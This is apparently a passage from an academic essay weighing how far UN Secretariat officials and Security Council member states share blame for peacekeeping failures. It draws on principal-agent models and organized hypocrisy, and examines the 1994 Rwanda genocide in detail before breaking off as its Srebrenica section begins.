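Organizations do not always accept blame quietly either. In *No Defenseless Scapegoats!*, Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl found that organizations' representatives sometimes ignore criticism from member states, and sometimes blur their own responsibility or attack the members. Blame-shifting therefore looks like the weakest of the four mechanisms. It can explain why a government tolerates a failing organization, but it explains much less about why the organization failed.

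### Who writes the record

Blame-shifting can mislead researchers even when it does not fool voters, because scholars rely heavily on official inquiries. Whoever orders an inquiry usually chooses its members, its questions and the files they can see. A secretary-general who commissions one depends on the governments it might criticize. The UN's Srebrenica report held "the international community" partly responsible, a phrase that identifies no government.

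Inquiries sometimes blame governments, including the one that ordered them. President Emmanuel Macron appointed the Duclert Commission to study France's role in Rwanda, and in 2021 it found that France bore "an overwhelming responsibility" for a political, institutional and moral failure. The finding came 27 years after the genocide, when most of the leaders concerned had left office. Rwanda's government commissioned its own report from an American law firm, which accused France of having "tried to bury its past". Rwanda had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but both inquiries found that France bore serious responsibility, and their sponsors had different reasons for ordering them.

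The Security Council does much of its bargaining in private. Melvern could describe its debates on Rwanda because she had obtained a leaked 155-page record of secret meetings. Most researchers have no such record. If they can read the Secretariat's cables but not the instructions governments sent to their ambassadors, they will find plenty of evidence of what officials believed and much less of what states chose. This unequal access makes the culture explanation look stronger than it should.

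### The danger of explaining everything

A theory that infers what powerful states wanted from whether a mission succeeded or failed fits every possible outcome, and it assumes that the secretariat is irrelevant. Missing records encourage this kind of reasoning. Barnett and Finnemore add that they had found no detailed study supporting the picture of an organization as a passive machine. Research on UN peacekeeping and reconstruction described an agenda within the UN that often brought it into conflict with member states.

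The best reply is to rely on what governments did at the time. Vetoes, abstentions, refused requests for troops, budget cuts and unpaid bills often leave a dated record. Germany abstained when the Security Council voted on Libya in 2011 and refused to contribute to joint military missions, so researchers need not infer its position from how the war turned out. Such evidence could also count against the state-centred explanation if it showed that a mission failed even though governments had given officials what they asked for.

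Even a well-documented refusal by governments proves only that they removed an option. Officials still had to choose among the rest, and may have chosen badly. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Managing Peace Operations* (2025) accepts that divisions between states contributed to the current crisis in UN peacekeeping, but argues that the "structures, processes, and mindsets of the Secretariat are also to blame".

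## The case for shared causes

When governments take away the good options and officials then choose badly among the rest, both have helped to cause the failure. *The politics of IO performance* (Gutner and Thompson 2010) starts from the premise that an organization's performance reflects the behaviour of both its member states and its staff. This premise is so general that it is hard to dispute and not very useful. It is more useful when divided into three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that governments that disagree give the staff both freedom and contradictory orders; that an organization facing incompatible demands tends to promise one thing and do another; and that officials stop proposing what they expect powerful governments to reject.

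### How disagreement among governments frees the staff

The simplest principal-agent models have one principal, but international organizations have many. Nielson and Tierney (2003), in *Delegation to International Organizations*, built a model that allows for multiple principals sharing an agent and long chains of delegation. An instruction might pass from a parliament to a foreign ministry, an ambassador, the Security Council, the Secretariat and finally a commander in the field, and can change at every step.

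In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues count as principals only those who can both grant authority and take it back. Security Council members are jointly a principal because they create a mission by a joint vote and can end it. Each government that lends a battalion is also a principal in its own right, because it can recall its soldiers. A force commander may therefore have to reconcile one mandate from the Council with separate instructions from a dozen defence ministries.

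Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish discretion from autonomy. Principals grant discretion when they set a goal and leave the method to the agent. Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains once the principals' controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, for example, had wide discretion over which sites to visit, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members kept pressing for particular results.

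A simple model shows how disagreement among governments gives officials autonomy. Suppose three governments must decide how forcefully a mission should act, on a scale from 0 (only observe) to 10 (fight any attacker). They prefer 2, 5 and 8, and each likes a policy less the further it is from its own choice. If any change needs unanimous consent, officials can adopt any level from 2 to 8 and keep it, because at least one government would be worse off under any change and would block it. If a majority can change the policy, officials have almost no freedom, because two of the three governments will always vote to move it closer to 5. If the governments instead preferred 4, 5 and 6, officials would have only a third as much room under the unanimity rule.

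The same disagreement also leads to bad orders. Governments that want 2 and 8 can both vote for a resolution telling a mission to stay impartial and protect civilians, since each can read its own policy into the text. If officials then settle on 3 and a massacre follows, the governments are responsible for allowing such a wide range and the officials for choosing 3. Patz and Goetz, in *Coping with Budget Pressures*, trace budget pressure at the UN to disagreement as well, in this case over members' collective priorities.

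Some tasks would be difficult even if governments agreed. Gutner (2005), in *Explaining the Gaps between Mandate and Performance*, uses the term "antinomic delegation" for cases where states give an organization complex tasks that are hard to build into its routines. She thinks this helps explain why the World Bank's environmental record stayed uneven after numerous reforms.

Cortell and Peterson's *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations* combines the two rival explanations, using professional culture to explain what staff want and an organization's powers and voting rules to explain whether they can get it. The World Health Organization did not issue travel warnings before the SARS epidemic, and its own medical professionals started the change. Judges at the World Trade Organization opened its dispute proceedings to non-state actors. Both groups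 needed support from some member states, but moved policy away from what the members had intended.

Neither change was a failure, so the freedom that disagreement creates can also have good results. Cortell and Peterson add that nearly every organization's members disagree to some degree. Disagreement alone therefore can't explain why only some secretariats gain freedom.

### Why organizations promise one thing and do another

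The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson distinguished organizations that survive by producing something, such as factories, from those that survive by reflecting conflicting demands, such as parliaments. A factory that announces one plan and follows another will soon be in trouble, but a parliament can benefit from a gap between words and actions, because it can satisfy one group with a declaration and another with what it does. Brunsson called this organized hypocrisy. Sociologists have described something similar in companies that set up affirmative action offices without changing whom they hired.

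Lipson (2002) argues in *Peacekeeping* that the UN is closer to the parliament. Governments and the public expect peacekeepers to be effective while keeping the consent of the warring parties, and to stay impartial while using force against those who attack civilians. They also expect the UN to respect both sovereignty and human rights. There is no agreed way to measure how well a mission is doing, which makes it easier for the UN's actions to differ from its words. Lipson found support for this idea in changes to peacekeeping doctrine during the 1990s, but he designed the study only to check whether the idea was plausible enough to pursue.

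This explanation spans several of Barnett and Finnemore's four types. The pressures come from outside and are partly material and partly cultural, but the behaviour they produce happens inside the organization and looks like a failing of the staff. Lipson (2006), in *Dilemmas of Global Governance*, adds that nobody has to intend the inconsistency. One department may draft an ambitious promise while another plans a mission with the few troops available.

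The political scientist Stephen Krasner uses the same term for something more deliberate: rulers pay lip service to a norm such as sovereignty and break it when their interests require. If a government votes to protect a town after deciding to send no soldiers, the case fits Krasner's account and the government is to blame. If the promise and the plan came from offices that hardly spoke to each other, the failure is organizational, though governments may have made it likely by asking for both. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would need to find out whether the people who made the promise knew that nobody could keep it.

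Incompatible demands do not excuse everything officials do. Officials may be unable to close the gap between a promise and the available troops, but they can usually tell the Council how large the gap is.

### Why officials stop asking

Cortell and Peterson expect that staff who see themselves mainly as dependent on states will carry out their mandate in ways that suit those states. Such staff may drop an idea before any government has to reject it. A powerful state then gets its way without vetoing or even discussing the idea, because the staff are in the habit of making modest proposals.

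Suppose officials can request either a large force that would protect 10,000 people or a small one that would protect 2,000. They are sure governments will approve the small force. If they request the large one and governments refuse, there will be no time for a second request, so no force will be sent. Requesting the large force protects more people on average only if the chance of approval is above one in five. Officials who put the chance at one in ten will request the small force even if they care only about saving lives.

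| | Governments would refuse the large force | Governments would approve the large force |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials request the small force** | 2,000 people protected | 2,000 people protected |
| **Officials request the large force** | Nobody protected | 10,000 people protected |

If officials are cautious and governments are unwilling, the large force is sent only if both change. More generous governments may still send only the small force, because officials will keep requesting it out of habit. Making only the officials bolder leads to a worse result, because governments refuse the large force and send nobody.

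Slightly different facts lead to the opposite conclusion. If the governments would have agreed to a larger force all along, bolder officials alone would have protected another 8,000 people. More generous governments alone would have been enough if the governments were unwilling but the officials adjusted quickly to any change in that position. In all of these cases, the written record could show the same request for a small force, followed by its approval.

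Officials who left out a large force because they expected governments to reject it also have a good defence only if a refusal would have done real damage. If they can propose both a large and a small force to the Council, and governments that reject the large one will still approve the small one, leaving out the large force protects nobody. UN officials often did present several options. One thing to look for in the record on Rwanda is whether a refusal would have done real damage.

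### Piiparinen's objection to looking for culprits

Anticipation still involves two identifiable parties, each making decisions. Touko Piiparinen, in *Related powers of the United Nations* (2009), thinks that much of the literature on the UN wrongly reduces everything the organization does to the decisions of individual actors. Scholars who do this blame either selfish great powers or negligent officials for Rwanda, and overlook the system in which both worked. Piiparinen accepts that the motive for staying out of Rwanda lay with member states, but he wants to know how ordinary diplomats and officials could carry on as usual during a genocide.

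Piiparinen's best evidence is that Council members saw the conflict in strikingly similar ways. Nigeria, which had no veto, saw it as the United States did. He concludes that the great powers' vetoes and interests cannot fully explain what happened, and that part of the cause lay in mechanisms that arise only when states and UN institutions interact.

Early warning was meant to be one such mechanism. The Council held a summit in January 1992 and asked Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali how the UN could better prevent conflicts. He replied with *An Agenda for Peace*, which proposed ways of detecting them early. Governments and the Secretariat both took part in this effort, so it would be odd to blame only one of them for its failure in Rwanda two years later.

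Piiparinen is right that a shared misunderstanding can do as much harm as a selfish decision, but the origin of the misunderstanding also needs explaining. The Council members' agreement is evidence of the staff's influence if they took their picture of the war from the Secretariat's briefings, but it is evidence for the state-centred explanation if they adopted that picture because it gave them a reason to stay out.

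### Does sharing the blame reduce it?

The moral question is whether a party that caused only part of a disaster deserves only part of the blame. Erskine, in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect*, first argues that a group can bear duties and blame if it has a lasting identity beyond that of its members, a way of reaching decisions that can differ from their individual positions, the means to act on those decisions and a conception of itself as a unit. She thinks most states and the UN qualify.

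The "international community" fails both Erskine's test and Collins's, although Kofi Annan called it "guilty of sins of omission" over Rwanda. Erskine thinks blaming it is harmful because doing so wastes a chance to find out what went wrong.

Even a group with all five features can have a duty to do something only if it has enough independence to do it. The Secretariat has no soldiers, so it cannot have a duty to send them, but it can have a duty to pass on a warning.

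Kovras (2011), in *The UN's Moral Responsibility in the 'Spill-Over' of Genocide from Rwanda*, applies Erskine's conditions to the UN and finds that its organs bear different degrees of responsibility. He asks whether the UN had enough information, judged that the information called for action, and then acted appropriately. He cites Barnett and Finnemore's work on bureaucratic culture to show that the UN has an identity of its own. The theory used to blame the staff therefore also helps to justify blaming the UN as an organization, which would make little sense if governments controlled everything it did.

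Erskine argues that an organization, its member states and individual officials can all be responsible for their part in the same disaster, and that blaming one does not clear the others. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, neither deserves half the blame just because the other was there.

Kovras also holds that the UN is responsible only if it could have acted differently and could have influenced the outcome. This condition is harder to apply when causes are shared. In the example of the two forces, cautious officials can say that governments would have refused the large force, and unwilling governments can say that nobody asked them for it. Each is right that changing its own conduct alone would not have protected any more people. On a strict reading of the condition, nobody is responsible for leaving 8,000 people without protection.

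That conclusion is hard to accept. Judging each party by what it could have done itself makes more sense. Officials could have described the danger accurately and said how many troops it required, and governments could have made clear that they would consider a request for a large force.

Belonging to a group can still reduce a state's share of the blame. A reply to Erskine in Ethics & International Affairs (2014) argues that it can be wrong to punish individual members of a coalition, because the need to reach a unified decision constrained each of them. The same reasoning applies to the Security Council. A government that argued for a large force but settled for a small one deserves less blame than the governments that refused a larger one.

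But a deadlocked Council does not always excuse a state's inaction. Erskine argues that states sometimes have a moral duty to form a temporary coalition and act when the UN does not. She treats whether such a coalition would have legal authority as a separate question.

### How much did each contribute?

The main weakness of the shared-cause position is that it leaves open how much each party contributed. Someone with the political support for only one reform needs to know whether to change how officials work or what governments are willing to commit. Gutner and Thompson say it is hard to separate an organization's own effect on performance from other influences. Sometimes the effects cannot be separated even in principle. If the large force arrives only when officials and governments both change, the additional 8,000 people are protected because both changed, and any percentage assigned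 to either party would be arbitrary.

Better data may not settle the matter. Nielson and Tierney tested their model on the World Bank's reforms and lending from 1980 to 2000, a much fuller record than most peacekeeping missions leave. Gutner also favoured principal-agent theory, but she disagreed with them about what the evidence showed, criticized their methods and data, and questioned whether the model was new. Nielson and Tierney replied in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing* (2005).

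"Both" could also become the answer to every case, so the shared-causes position is more useful when it predicts which cause will matter most. Staff culture should have little effect where governments agree and supervise closely, and a large effect where they are divided and any one of them can block a change. Officials who could have asked governments for help with little effort or risk, but never did, should bear more of the blame. Checking these predictions requires a record of what officials knew and requested, and of what governments were willing to give.

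## Rwanda in 1994: what officials withheld and what governments refused

Much of that record is now public for Rwanda. Researchers can read many of the cables between the UN force and New York. *Inside the UN Security Council* (Dobbs, 2014) describes nearly 300 formerly secret diplomatic cables, many of them ambassadors' reports home from closed Council meetings. Researchers can now tell who made most of the important decisions and what each person knew.

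Civil war broke out in 1990 between a government dominated by the Hutu majority and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel movement made up mainly of Tutsi exiles. In August 1993 the two sides signed the Arusha accords, agreeing to share power, merge their armies and invite a neutral international force. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. Within hours, Hutu extremists began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu politicians. About 800,000 people died in roughly 100 days, according to the independent UN inquiry led in 1999 by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister.

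### A small force with a narrow mandate

Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who would command the UN force, went to Rwanda in August 1993 to work out how many troops it needed. Carlsson's inquiry gives his team's figure as 4,500, but the number may have started higher. According to *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2014), the record of a conference in The Hague attended by many of those involved, Dallaire first recommended about 8,000. Iqbal Riza, Kofi Annan's deputy in the peacekeeping department, recalled that "we beat this down to about 5,000 or 5,500".

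Officials in New York did not expect the Council to approve even 4,500 troops, so the Secretary-General asked for 2,548. The inquiry thought the officials were probably right. The United States had suggested a symbolic presence of 100, and France, which wanted a UN force in Rwanda, thought 1,000 would be enough.

Dallaire had also planned without seeing a report by the UN's own human rights investigator, Bacre Waly Ndiaye, which the UN published a week after the parties signed the accords. Ndiaye had found that killers were targeting Tutsi solely because of their ethnicity, and he discussed whether this was genocide. Nobody gave the report to Dallaire's team. He told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered the number of troops if he had seen it. The Secretariat was responsible for this failure, and no government had asked it to withhold the report.

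Governments made the next cut. The Secretary-General had proposed that the force help recover illegal weapons. US amendments weakened the draft, and when the Council created the force, known as UNAMIR, on 5 October 1993, it left arms recovery out. UNAMIR would only "contribute to the security" of Kigali, the capital, within a weapons-secure area that the Rwandan parties themselves were to establish.

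On 23 November Dallaire sent New York draft rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force. One paragraph would have allowed them to use all available means to stop crimes against humanity. Headquarters never formally replied. Major-General Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser, later said he thought the draft was good but the UN had no procedure for approving such rules. Dallaire took the silence as consent, while another senior member of UNAMIR's command told the inquiry that he ignored the rules because they did not match reality.

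At the Hague conference, Riza said his department had discussed the draft "very, very intensively" and concluded that the mandate did not allow even deterrent action. If so, officials reached a conclusion but did not tell the commander. Sir David Hannay, the British ambassador in 1994, said that the Council never negotiates rules of engagement, which would make the Secretariat alone responsible for this omission.

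Belgium sent half the battalion of 800 the UN had requested, and the troops who arrived were badly equipped. The Bangladeshi contingent came without basic supplies, and only five of the 22 armoured carriers UNAMIR had asked for arrived in working order.

### The cable of 11 January

On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled Baril about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, a militia tied to the president's party. The informant said he had been ordered to register every Tutsi in Kigali, and he suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also said the militia planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent, the strongest in the force. In return for protection, he offered to show the UN a store of at least 135 weapons. Dallaire said he would act within 36 hours and asked for guidance only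 on protecting the informant. He admitted that it might all be a trap.

Baril shared the cable with Annan, Riza and Hedi Annabi, who ran the peacekeeping department's Africa section. Replying in Annan's name, Riza first told the mission to do nothing until it had clear guidance, and then refused permission for the raid because it went beyond the mandate. He told Dallaire and Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, the civilian head of the mission, to brief the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States and then take the information to President Habyarimana. Above all, he told them to avoid anything that "might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions". Habyarimana said he knew nothing and promised to investigate. The head of his party reportedly responded by ordering the militia's weapons to be handed out faster.

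Officials in New York had some reason for caution. In a separate study of the cable, Dobbs (2014) identifies the informant as Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, who exaggerated his own importance and misled the peacekeepers on several points. A Belgian intelligence analyst thought him unreliable because he was a deserter. Years later, judges at the international tribunal for Rwanda doubted that he had been told to list all the Tutsi in Kigali, and were not convinced that the militia was arming to exterminate them.

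But on 12 January Turatsinze showed a peacekeeper about 50 rifles at the ruling party's headquarters, and the next evening he led UN officers to three more stores. This confirmed that the weapons existed, which was the part of his story that mattered most for a raid. On 3 February, Annan's department still insisted that UNAMIR could not take an active role in recovering weapons.

The culture of neutrality that Barnett and Finnemore describe could explain this caution, but so could the Council's conduct. Its members had deliberately removed arms recovery from the mandate three months earlier. Dobbs writes that the United States and other permanent members were pressing the department daily to avoid a repeat of Somalia, where UN and American soldiers had died in 1993. Riza said those deaths were "very much in our minds". The inquiry saw no reason to criticize his reading of the mandate.

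The inquiry did criticize what officials failed to do afterwards. Annan and Riza did not brief the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali. They did not tell the Council about the warning, even when Booh-Booh reported on 2 February that Habyarimana had done nothing. The inquiry also found no evidence that officials told the Council the mission's mandate was dangerously weak and asked for a stronger one, so governments apparently never had to refuse such a request.

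The silence may also have damaged the UN's strategy. On 14 January Boutros-Ghali told Habyarimana that the UN would have to leave unless the parties made progress, and on 1 March he warned a Rwandan envoy that it might leave within 15 days. If the informant was right, the extremists wanted the UN to leave. Boutros-Ghali's office had received the cable, but he said he did not see it until later.

### Who knew what

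At the time, Boutros-Ghali's own rule was that only his personal representative, Chinmaya Gharekhan, could brief the Council on his behalf. Riza told the Hague conference that this had left his department "stymied", because it could not inform the Council without clearance from the Secretary-General's office. Hannay called the arrangement "completely disastrous" and had complained to Boutros-Ghali about it.

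Boutros-Ghali later wrote that Gharekhan had told the Council about UNAMIR's reports on 12 January. This surprised Karel Kovanda, the Czech ambassador, who had presided over the Council that month and remembered no such briefing. In *The Czech Republic on the UN Security Council*, Kovanda describes challenging Boutros-Ghali about it in December 1995. They agreed to disagree. Carlsson's inquiry concluded that officials had not informed the Council.

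Secretariat officials said they felt limited in what they could report to the Council because Rwanda had taken up an elected seat there in January 1994, so its government would hear whatever the members heard. This was one respectable reason for saying little, but it cannot explain why they withheld this particular warning, since Riza had already ordered the mission to give the information to Rwanda's president.

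The United States, France and Belgium did not depend on these briefings, because they had embassies in Kigali and UN officials had told them about the January warning. Human Rights Watch's *International Responsibility* (1999) reports that a Central Intelligence Agency analyst predicted in January that renewed conflict might kill half a million people, and that by February Belgian authorities feared genocide. French diplomats had warned as early as October 1990 that the war could lead to massacres and the "physical elimination" of 500,000 to 700,000 Tutsi.

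The three governments knew that the danger was serious, and they knew more than most of the Council, but this does not mean that they knew what was about to happen. According to a 2019 article in The Foreign Service Journal, the American embassy in Kigali warned Washington of massive political violence, based more on intuition than hard data, but did not foresee its scale.

Most elected members relied on the Secretariat for information. The nearest Czech embassy was in Kenya, and when Kovanda consulted the other members before taking over the presidency in January, most told him that the peace process was going rather well. Permanent members were not always better informed. Britain had no embassy in Rwanda, and a British official later told Kovanda that London had given Hannay almost no instructions except to follow the French.

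| | Before 6 April | From 6 to 21 April |
|---|---|---|
| **Secretariat** | Dallaire's cables on militias, weapons and a possible plan to exterminate Tutsi | Dallaire and Booh-Booh's cable of 8 April on a planned "campaign of terror" |
| **United States, France and Belgium** | The January warning, other briefings from UNAMIR, and their own diplomats and intelligence | Reports from their own diplomats and, for France and Belgium, from troops sent to evacuate foreigners |
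| **Elected members with no embassy in Rwanda** | General reports of violence and political deadlock | Briefings on fighting between factions, then newspapers and human rights groups |

The gap between what the Secretariat knew and what it told Council members continued after the killing began. On 8 April Dallaire and Booh-Booh told New York that the Presidential Guard was leading a well-planned campaign of terror that included massacres of Tutsi. But the Secretariat told Kovanda that the situation was "unclear". He understood it only about ten days after the crash, when he read a newspaper article by Frank Smyth of the campaign group Africa Watch. On 18 April he invited Alison Des Forges, a Rwanda specialist from the same group, to brief other elected members.

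### How the Council cut the force

On 7 April Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers who had been sent to protect the prime minister. On 12 April Belgium's foreign minister, Willy Claes, told Boutros-Ghali that the Belgian troops would leave, which the informant had said the extremists were hoping for. Claes said he wanted the rest of UNAMIR to leave with them, and he also rang the Czech foreign ministry to recommend a full withdrawal. Kovanda at first thought no country could advise better on Rwanda than Belgium, its former colonial ruler, but he later came to believe that Belgium was trying to disguise its own hasty exit.

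About 2,000 civilians had taken refuge with Belgian peacekeepers at a school in Kigali. After the peacekeepers left on 11 April, the militia and soldiers waiting outside massacred many of the civilians. Dallaire and his deputy said they had not ordered the evacuation, and the inquiry thought the order had probably come from the Belgian command within the force.

Officials in New York were considering withdrawal too. Riza raised it in a cable on 9 April. According to a British cable that Dobbs cites, Boutros-Ghali told his aides on 13 April that the force would have to leave. The next day he suggested that it stay without the Belgians. On 18 April the peacekeeping department proposed advising the Council to consider a total withdrawal. Dallaire objected and asked to keep at least 250 soldiers.

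The Secretariat then changed course. In a report dated 20 April, Boutros-Ghali gave the Council three options: add several thousand troops with authority to use force, cut UNAMIR to about 270, or withdraw it. He advised against withdrawal but did not formally recommend either of the other options. His spokesman, however, told the press that he wanted reinforcements. The inquiry thought he could have argued harder for reinforcements. He was away from New York for much of this period.

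The American position is clearer. On 12 April Ambassador Madeleine Albright suggested to Washington that the United States lead efforts to withdraw most of the force. Three days later, American diplomats told the Council that they would accept only a withdrawal. The National Security Archive's *22 Years Later, US Still Classifying "Bombshell" Plan to Pull Peacekeepers Out* (2016) shows that the State Department was still censoring its cable from that day, even though Czech, British, New Zealand and UN cables had already revealed what the Americans said.

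Nigeria had drafted a resolution to strengthen UNAMIR but dropped it for lack of support. Britain argued that Somalia had shown how quickly such a mission could go wrong. On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to cut the force to about 270.

Hannay later said that the Council had only recognized the departures that Belgium and Bangladesh had already decided on. Colin Keating of New Zealand, the Council's president that month, disagreed. He had negotiated with the Americans, and said that 270 was the only number they would accept. The troop numbers are more consistent with Keating's account. By Kovanda's count, about 1,700 soldiers and observers were still in Rwanda after the Belgians left. Bangladesh's withdrawal would have removed roughly 940 of them, leaving several hundred more than the Council's figure.

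### How governments failed to rebuild it

On 29 April Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider and to think about using force to stop the massacres. On 17 May the Council authorized 5,500 troops, after the United States had pressed to delay most of the deployment and to require the warring parties' consent. The RPF also opposed a larger force, because it was winning the war and feared that peacekeepers would get in the way. Its representatives said the genocide was almost over, although Human Rights Watch estimates that about 100,000 Tutsi were still alive and waiting for rescue.

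Officials now asked for troops with the Council's full authority. Boutros-Ghali wrote to African heads of state, and Booh-Booh toured the region. A few African governments offered soldiers if someone else would pay for and equip them. The United States took seven weeks to negotiate a lease for armoured carriers, and Britain supplied 50 trucks. On 25 July, more than two months after the vote, UNAMIR had 550 troops.

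Soldiers were available when a government wanted to send them. France offered in June to lead its own operation, and the Council approved it on 22 June. About 2,500 well-equipped French troops went in. Human Rights Watch credits them with saving 15,000 to 17,000 people, but says they also allowed officials responsible for the genocide to escape. It estimates that the 500 or so UN peacekeepers who had stayed in Rwanda protected about twice as many.

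The battalions did not come, even though the Secretariat had described the killing and asked for a large force, and the Council had agreed. Officials' beliefs about neutrality cannot explain this, which makes it the strongest evidence in the Rwanda case for blaming member states.

### What the inquiries found

Carlsson's inquiry concluded that the overriding failure was a lack of resources and of the will to make the necessary commitment. It added that the UN had made serious mistakes with the resources it did have. It held the Secretary-General, the Secretariat, the Security Council, UNAMIR and the wider membership responsible. In its view, even 2,500 properly trained, equipped and led soldiers should have been able to stop or at least limit the first massacres.

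The inquiry divided the blame differently for particular decisions. It blamed the weak mandate of October 1993 first on the Secretariat, which had analysed the peace process wrongly and asked for fewer troops than the field mission wanted, and second on governments that had pressed for a small force. It blamed the supply problems on both the peacekeeping department and the countries that sent troops without basic equipment. The Secretariat, the Council and UNAMIR's own leaders all made the most damaging misjudgement, which was to keep treating the genocide as a ceasefire that had broken down. Dallaire had reported massacres of Tutsi on 8 April, yet his own mission gave priority to the ceasefire for weeks.

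Annan had become Secretary-General by the time he appointed the inquiry, so its members were judging the man who had chosen them. They still criticized him by name for his handling of the January cable. The limits of their brief matter more than who appointed them. They had unrestricted access to UN files but could only invite governments to contribute. They examined national policies only where these had affected the UN's response, and left broader questions about individual countries to others. The inquiry's long list of Secretariat errors therefore partly reflects which archives were open to it.

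National inquiries have filled some of the gap. In 1997 the Belgian Senate criticized Belgium's military intelligence service for paying too little attention to the informant and turning down his requests for protection. In 2021 the Duclert Commission found that France bore overwhelming responsibility and that its leaders had been blind to the preparations for genocide by a regime they supported. It found no proof that they had been complicit in the genocide. These findings show that two governments with better information than the Council also misjudged or ignored what they had, though this does not excuse the Secretariat.

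### Would the Council have acted on the warnings?

The responses of the three governments that heard the January warning are the best evidence of how the others might have responded. None of the three proposed raiding the weapons stores. Belgium became alarmed, and in February Claes asked for a stronger mandate. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States and Britain refused to support anything that might cost more. Belgian records list other objections, including that using force would end the UN's neutrality. Belgium could not persuade them even with its own soldiers at risk, so a cable from Dallaire would probably have failed too.

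Later events support the same conclusion. When the Council cut the force on 21 April, every member knew that thousands of civilians were dying. Kovanda voted for the cut three days after hosting Des Forges's briefing. He had told her that even if the Council approved a rescue force the next day, it would take weeks or months to arrive. He now calls the vote the worst decision the Council could have taken.

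Some elected members, however, changed their minds quickly once they had good information. On 25 April the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières told Council members that Rwandan government forces were carrying out a policy of genocide, and Kovanda wrote to Prague the same day that this was a clear genocide. The Czech Republic, New Zealand, Spain and Argentina then pushed for a new force to protect civilians. Human Rights Watch argues that they might have done so in time if officials had informed them in January. Kovanda says only that the Council would have had "at least a chance".

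That chance was greater for some decisions than for others. Elected members could not supply a modern army or override an American veto. But a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, so seven of the ten elected members could have blocked the April cut by abstaining. The old mandate ran until late July. Belgium and Bangladesh would still have taken their soldiers home, but several hundred more peacekeepers might have stayed. About 500 peacekeepers protected so many people that the extra troops could have saved thousands of lives.

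The record also helps to judge officials who kept their requests small because they expected a refusal. They had a fair defence in September 1993, when no force existed yet, the United States wanted 100 soldiers, and a quarrel over 4,500 might have delayed or prevented the mission. By January 1994 the force was in Rwanda, and officials could pass on a warning without asking the Council to approve anything. Asking for a clearer mandate carried some risk, because Washington was looking for reasons to shorten the mission. But when Boutros-Ghali offered a large force as one of several options in April, the Council rejected it and chose another, so asking for more did not lose the UN the small force.

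### Could troops have arrived in time?

Dallaire maintained that he could have prevented most of the killing with enough troops and the right mandate. In 1997 a panel of senior officers from several countries met at Georgetown University to examine his claim. *Preventing Genocide* (Feil 1998) drew on their discussions and concluded that 5,000 modern troops, mostly from one country and sent between 7 and 21 April, could have significantly changed the outcome. They would have had to seize key points all over Rwanda at once. Feil thought this would have stopped the violence around Kigali and kept it from spreading to the countryside, though he accepted that the operation was risky.

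In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, Kuperman rejects this as a myth. He estimates that about 250,000 Tutsi were dead by 21 April, half of the roughly 500,000 he thinks died in all. Most had gathered in churches, schools and stadiums, where soldiers and militias could kill thousands in a day. Early news reports described a civil war, mostly in Kigali, and he argues that President Bill Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April. A serious intervention would have needed a division of about 15,000 troops. In his view, even a large force sent as soon as reports of genocide came in could not have saved half of the eventual victims.

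Feil and Kuperman partly answer different questions. Feil asks what troops could have done if they had arrived in the first two weeks. Kuperman starts from when a distant government could have recognized a genocide, which is close to the end of those two weeks. Much therefore depends on what governments knew and when. Human Rights Watch says that American, French and Belgian policymakers understood from the first hours that killers were targeting Tutsi because they were Tutsi. This is compatible with Kuperman's claim that the national scale of the killing became clear only later. But a government could see a reason to stop massacres in the capital without knowing the national scale.

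Kuperman's critics point out that some of the soldiers were already in Rwanda. In the week after the crash, the country had about 2,500 UN peacekeepers, 610 French troops and 500 to 700 Belgians sent to evacuate foreigners, with 280 American marines next door in Burundi. Dallaire asked the French and Belgian commanders to let him use their men to stop the massacres, and says the answer was "a categorical 'No'". Hubert Védrine, then an adviser to the French president, said that as far as he knew nobody had asked. A reply to Kuperman on Global Policy Forum's website argues that these troops together could have deterred the killers, and cites Belgian military records of peacekeepers doing so when they were allowed to use their weapons.

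Human Rights Watch puts the initial killers in Kigali at 1,500 to 2,000 elite troops and about 2,000 militiamen, and reports that the commander of the Belgian peacekeepers thought the combined foreign forces were strong enough to stop them. It also argues that the killing was so centralized that success in Kigali would soon have calmed the rest of the country. That claim is less certain, because Kigali held only a small share of Rwanda's population and massacres were already under way in many rural areas. But large-scale killing in the southern region of Butare did not begin until about 20 April, so early action might have spared many people there.

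A rescue also faced serious obstacles. The peacekeepers were short of ammunition, and most units had no more than two days' drinking water. The RPF threatened to treat foreign troops as hostile if they stayed too long, and the killers had already murdered Belgians. A quick, complete rescue was therefore unlikely, but the soldiers in Kigali might still have saved some people besides the foreigners they had come for.

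Kuperman's argument is strongest against the idea that the UN could have assembled a new force in April and stopped the genocide. It is weaker against using the troops already in Kigali, and by his own figures about 250,000 of the people later killed were still alive on 21 April. Only governments could have given the French and Belgian troops different orders, but the Secretariat could have given those governments and the rest of the Council three more months to consider doing so.

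## Srebrenica in 1995: safe areas without the means to defend them

UN officials were franker with the Security Council when planning the Bosnian safe areas than they were about Rwanda. They warned it that its plan would probably fail and asked for far more soldiers than governments would send. But many of the same officials were reluctant to use air power, the only effective weapon that governments supplied.

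War began in Bosnia in April 1992, as Yugoslavia was breaking up. Within two months Bosnian Serb forces had taken most of the land they wanted, and they killed or drove out many of the Bosnian Muslims, or Bosniaks, who lived there. Srebrenica, a small town near the Serbian border, held out under siege. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army under General Ratko Mladić captured it and killed about 8,000 men and boys. The fullest account of the UN's part is its own report, *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), by Kofi Annan, who had run the peacekeeping department for much of the war and was by then Secretary-General.

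### What the Council promised

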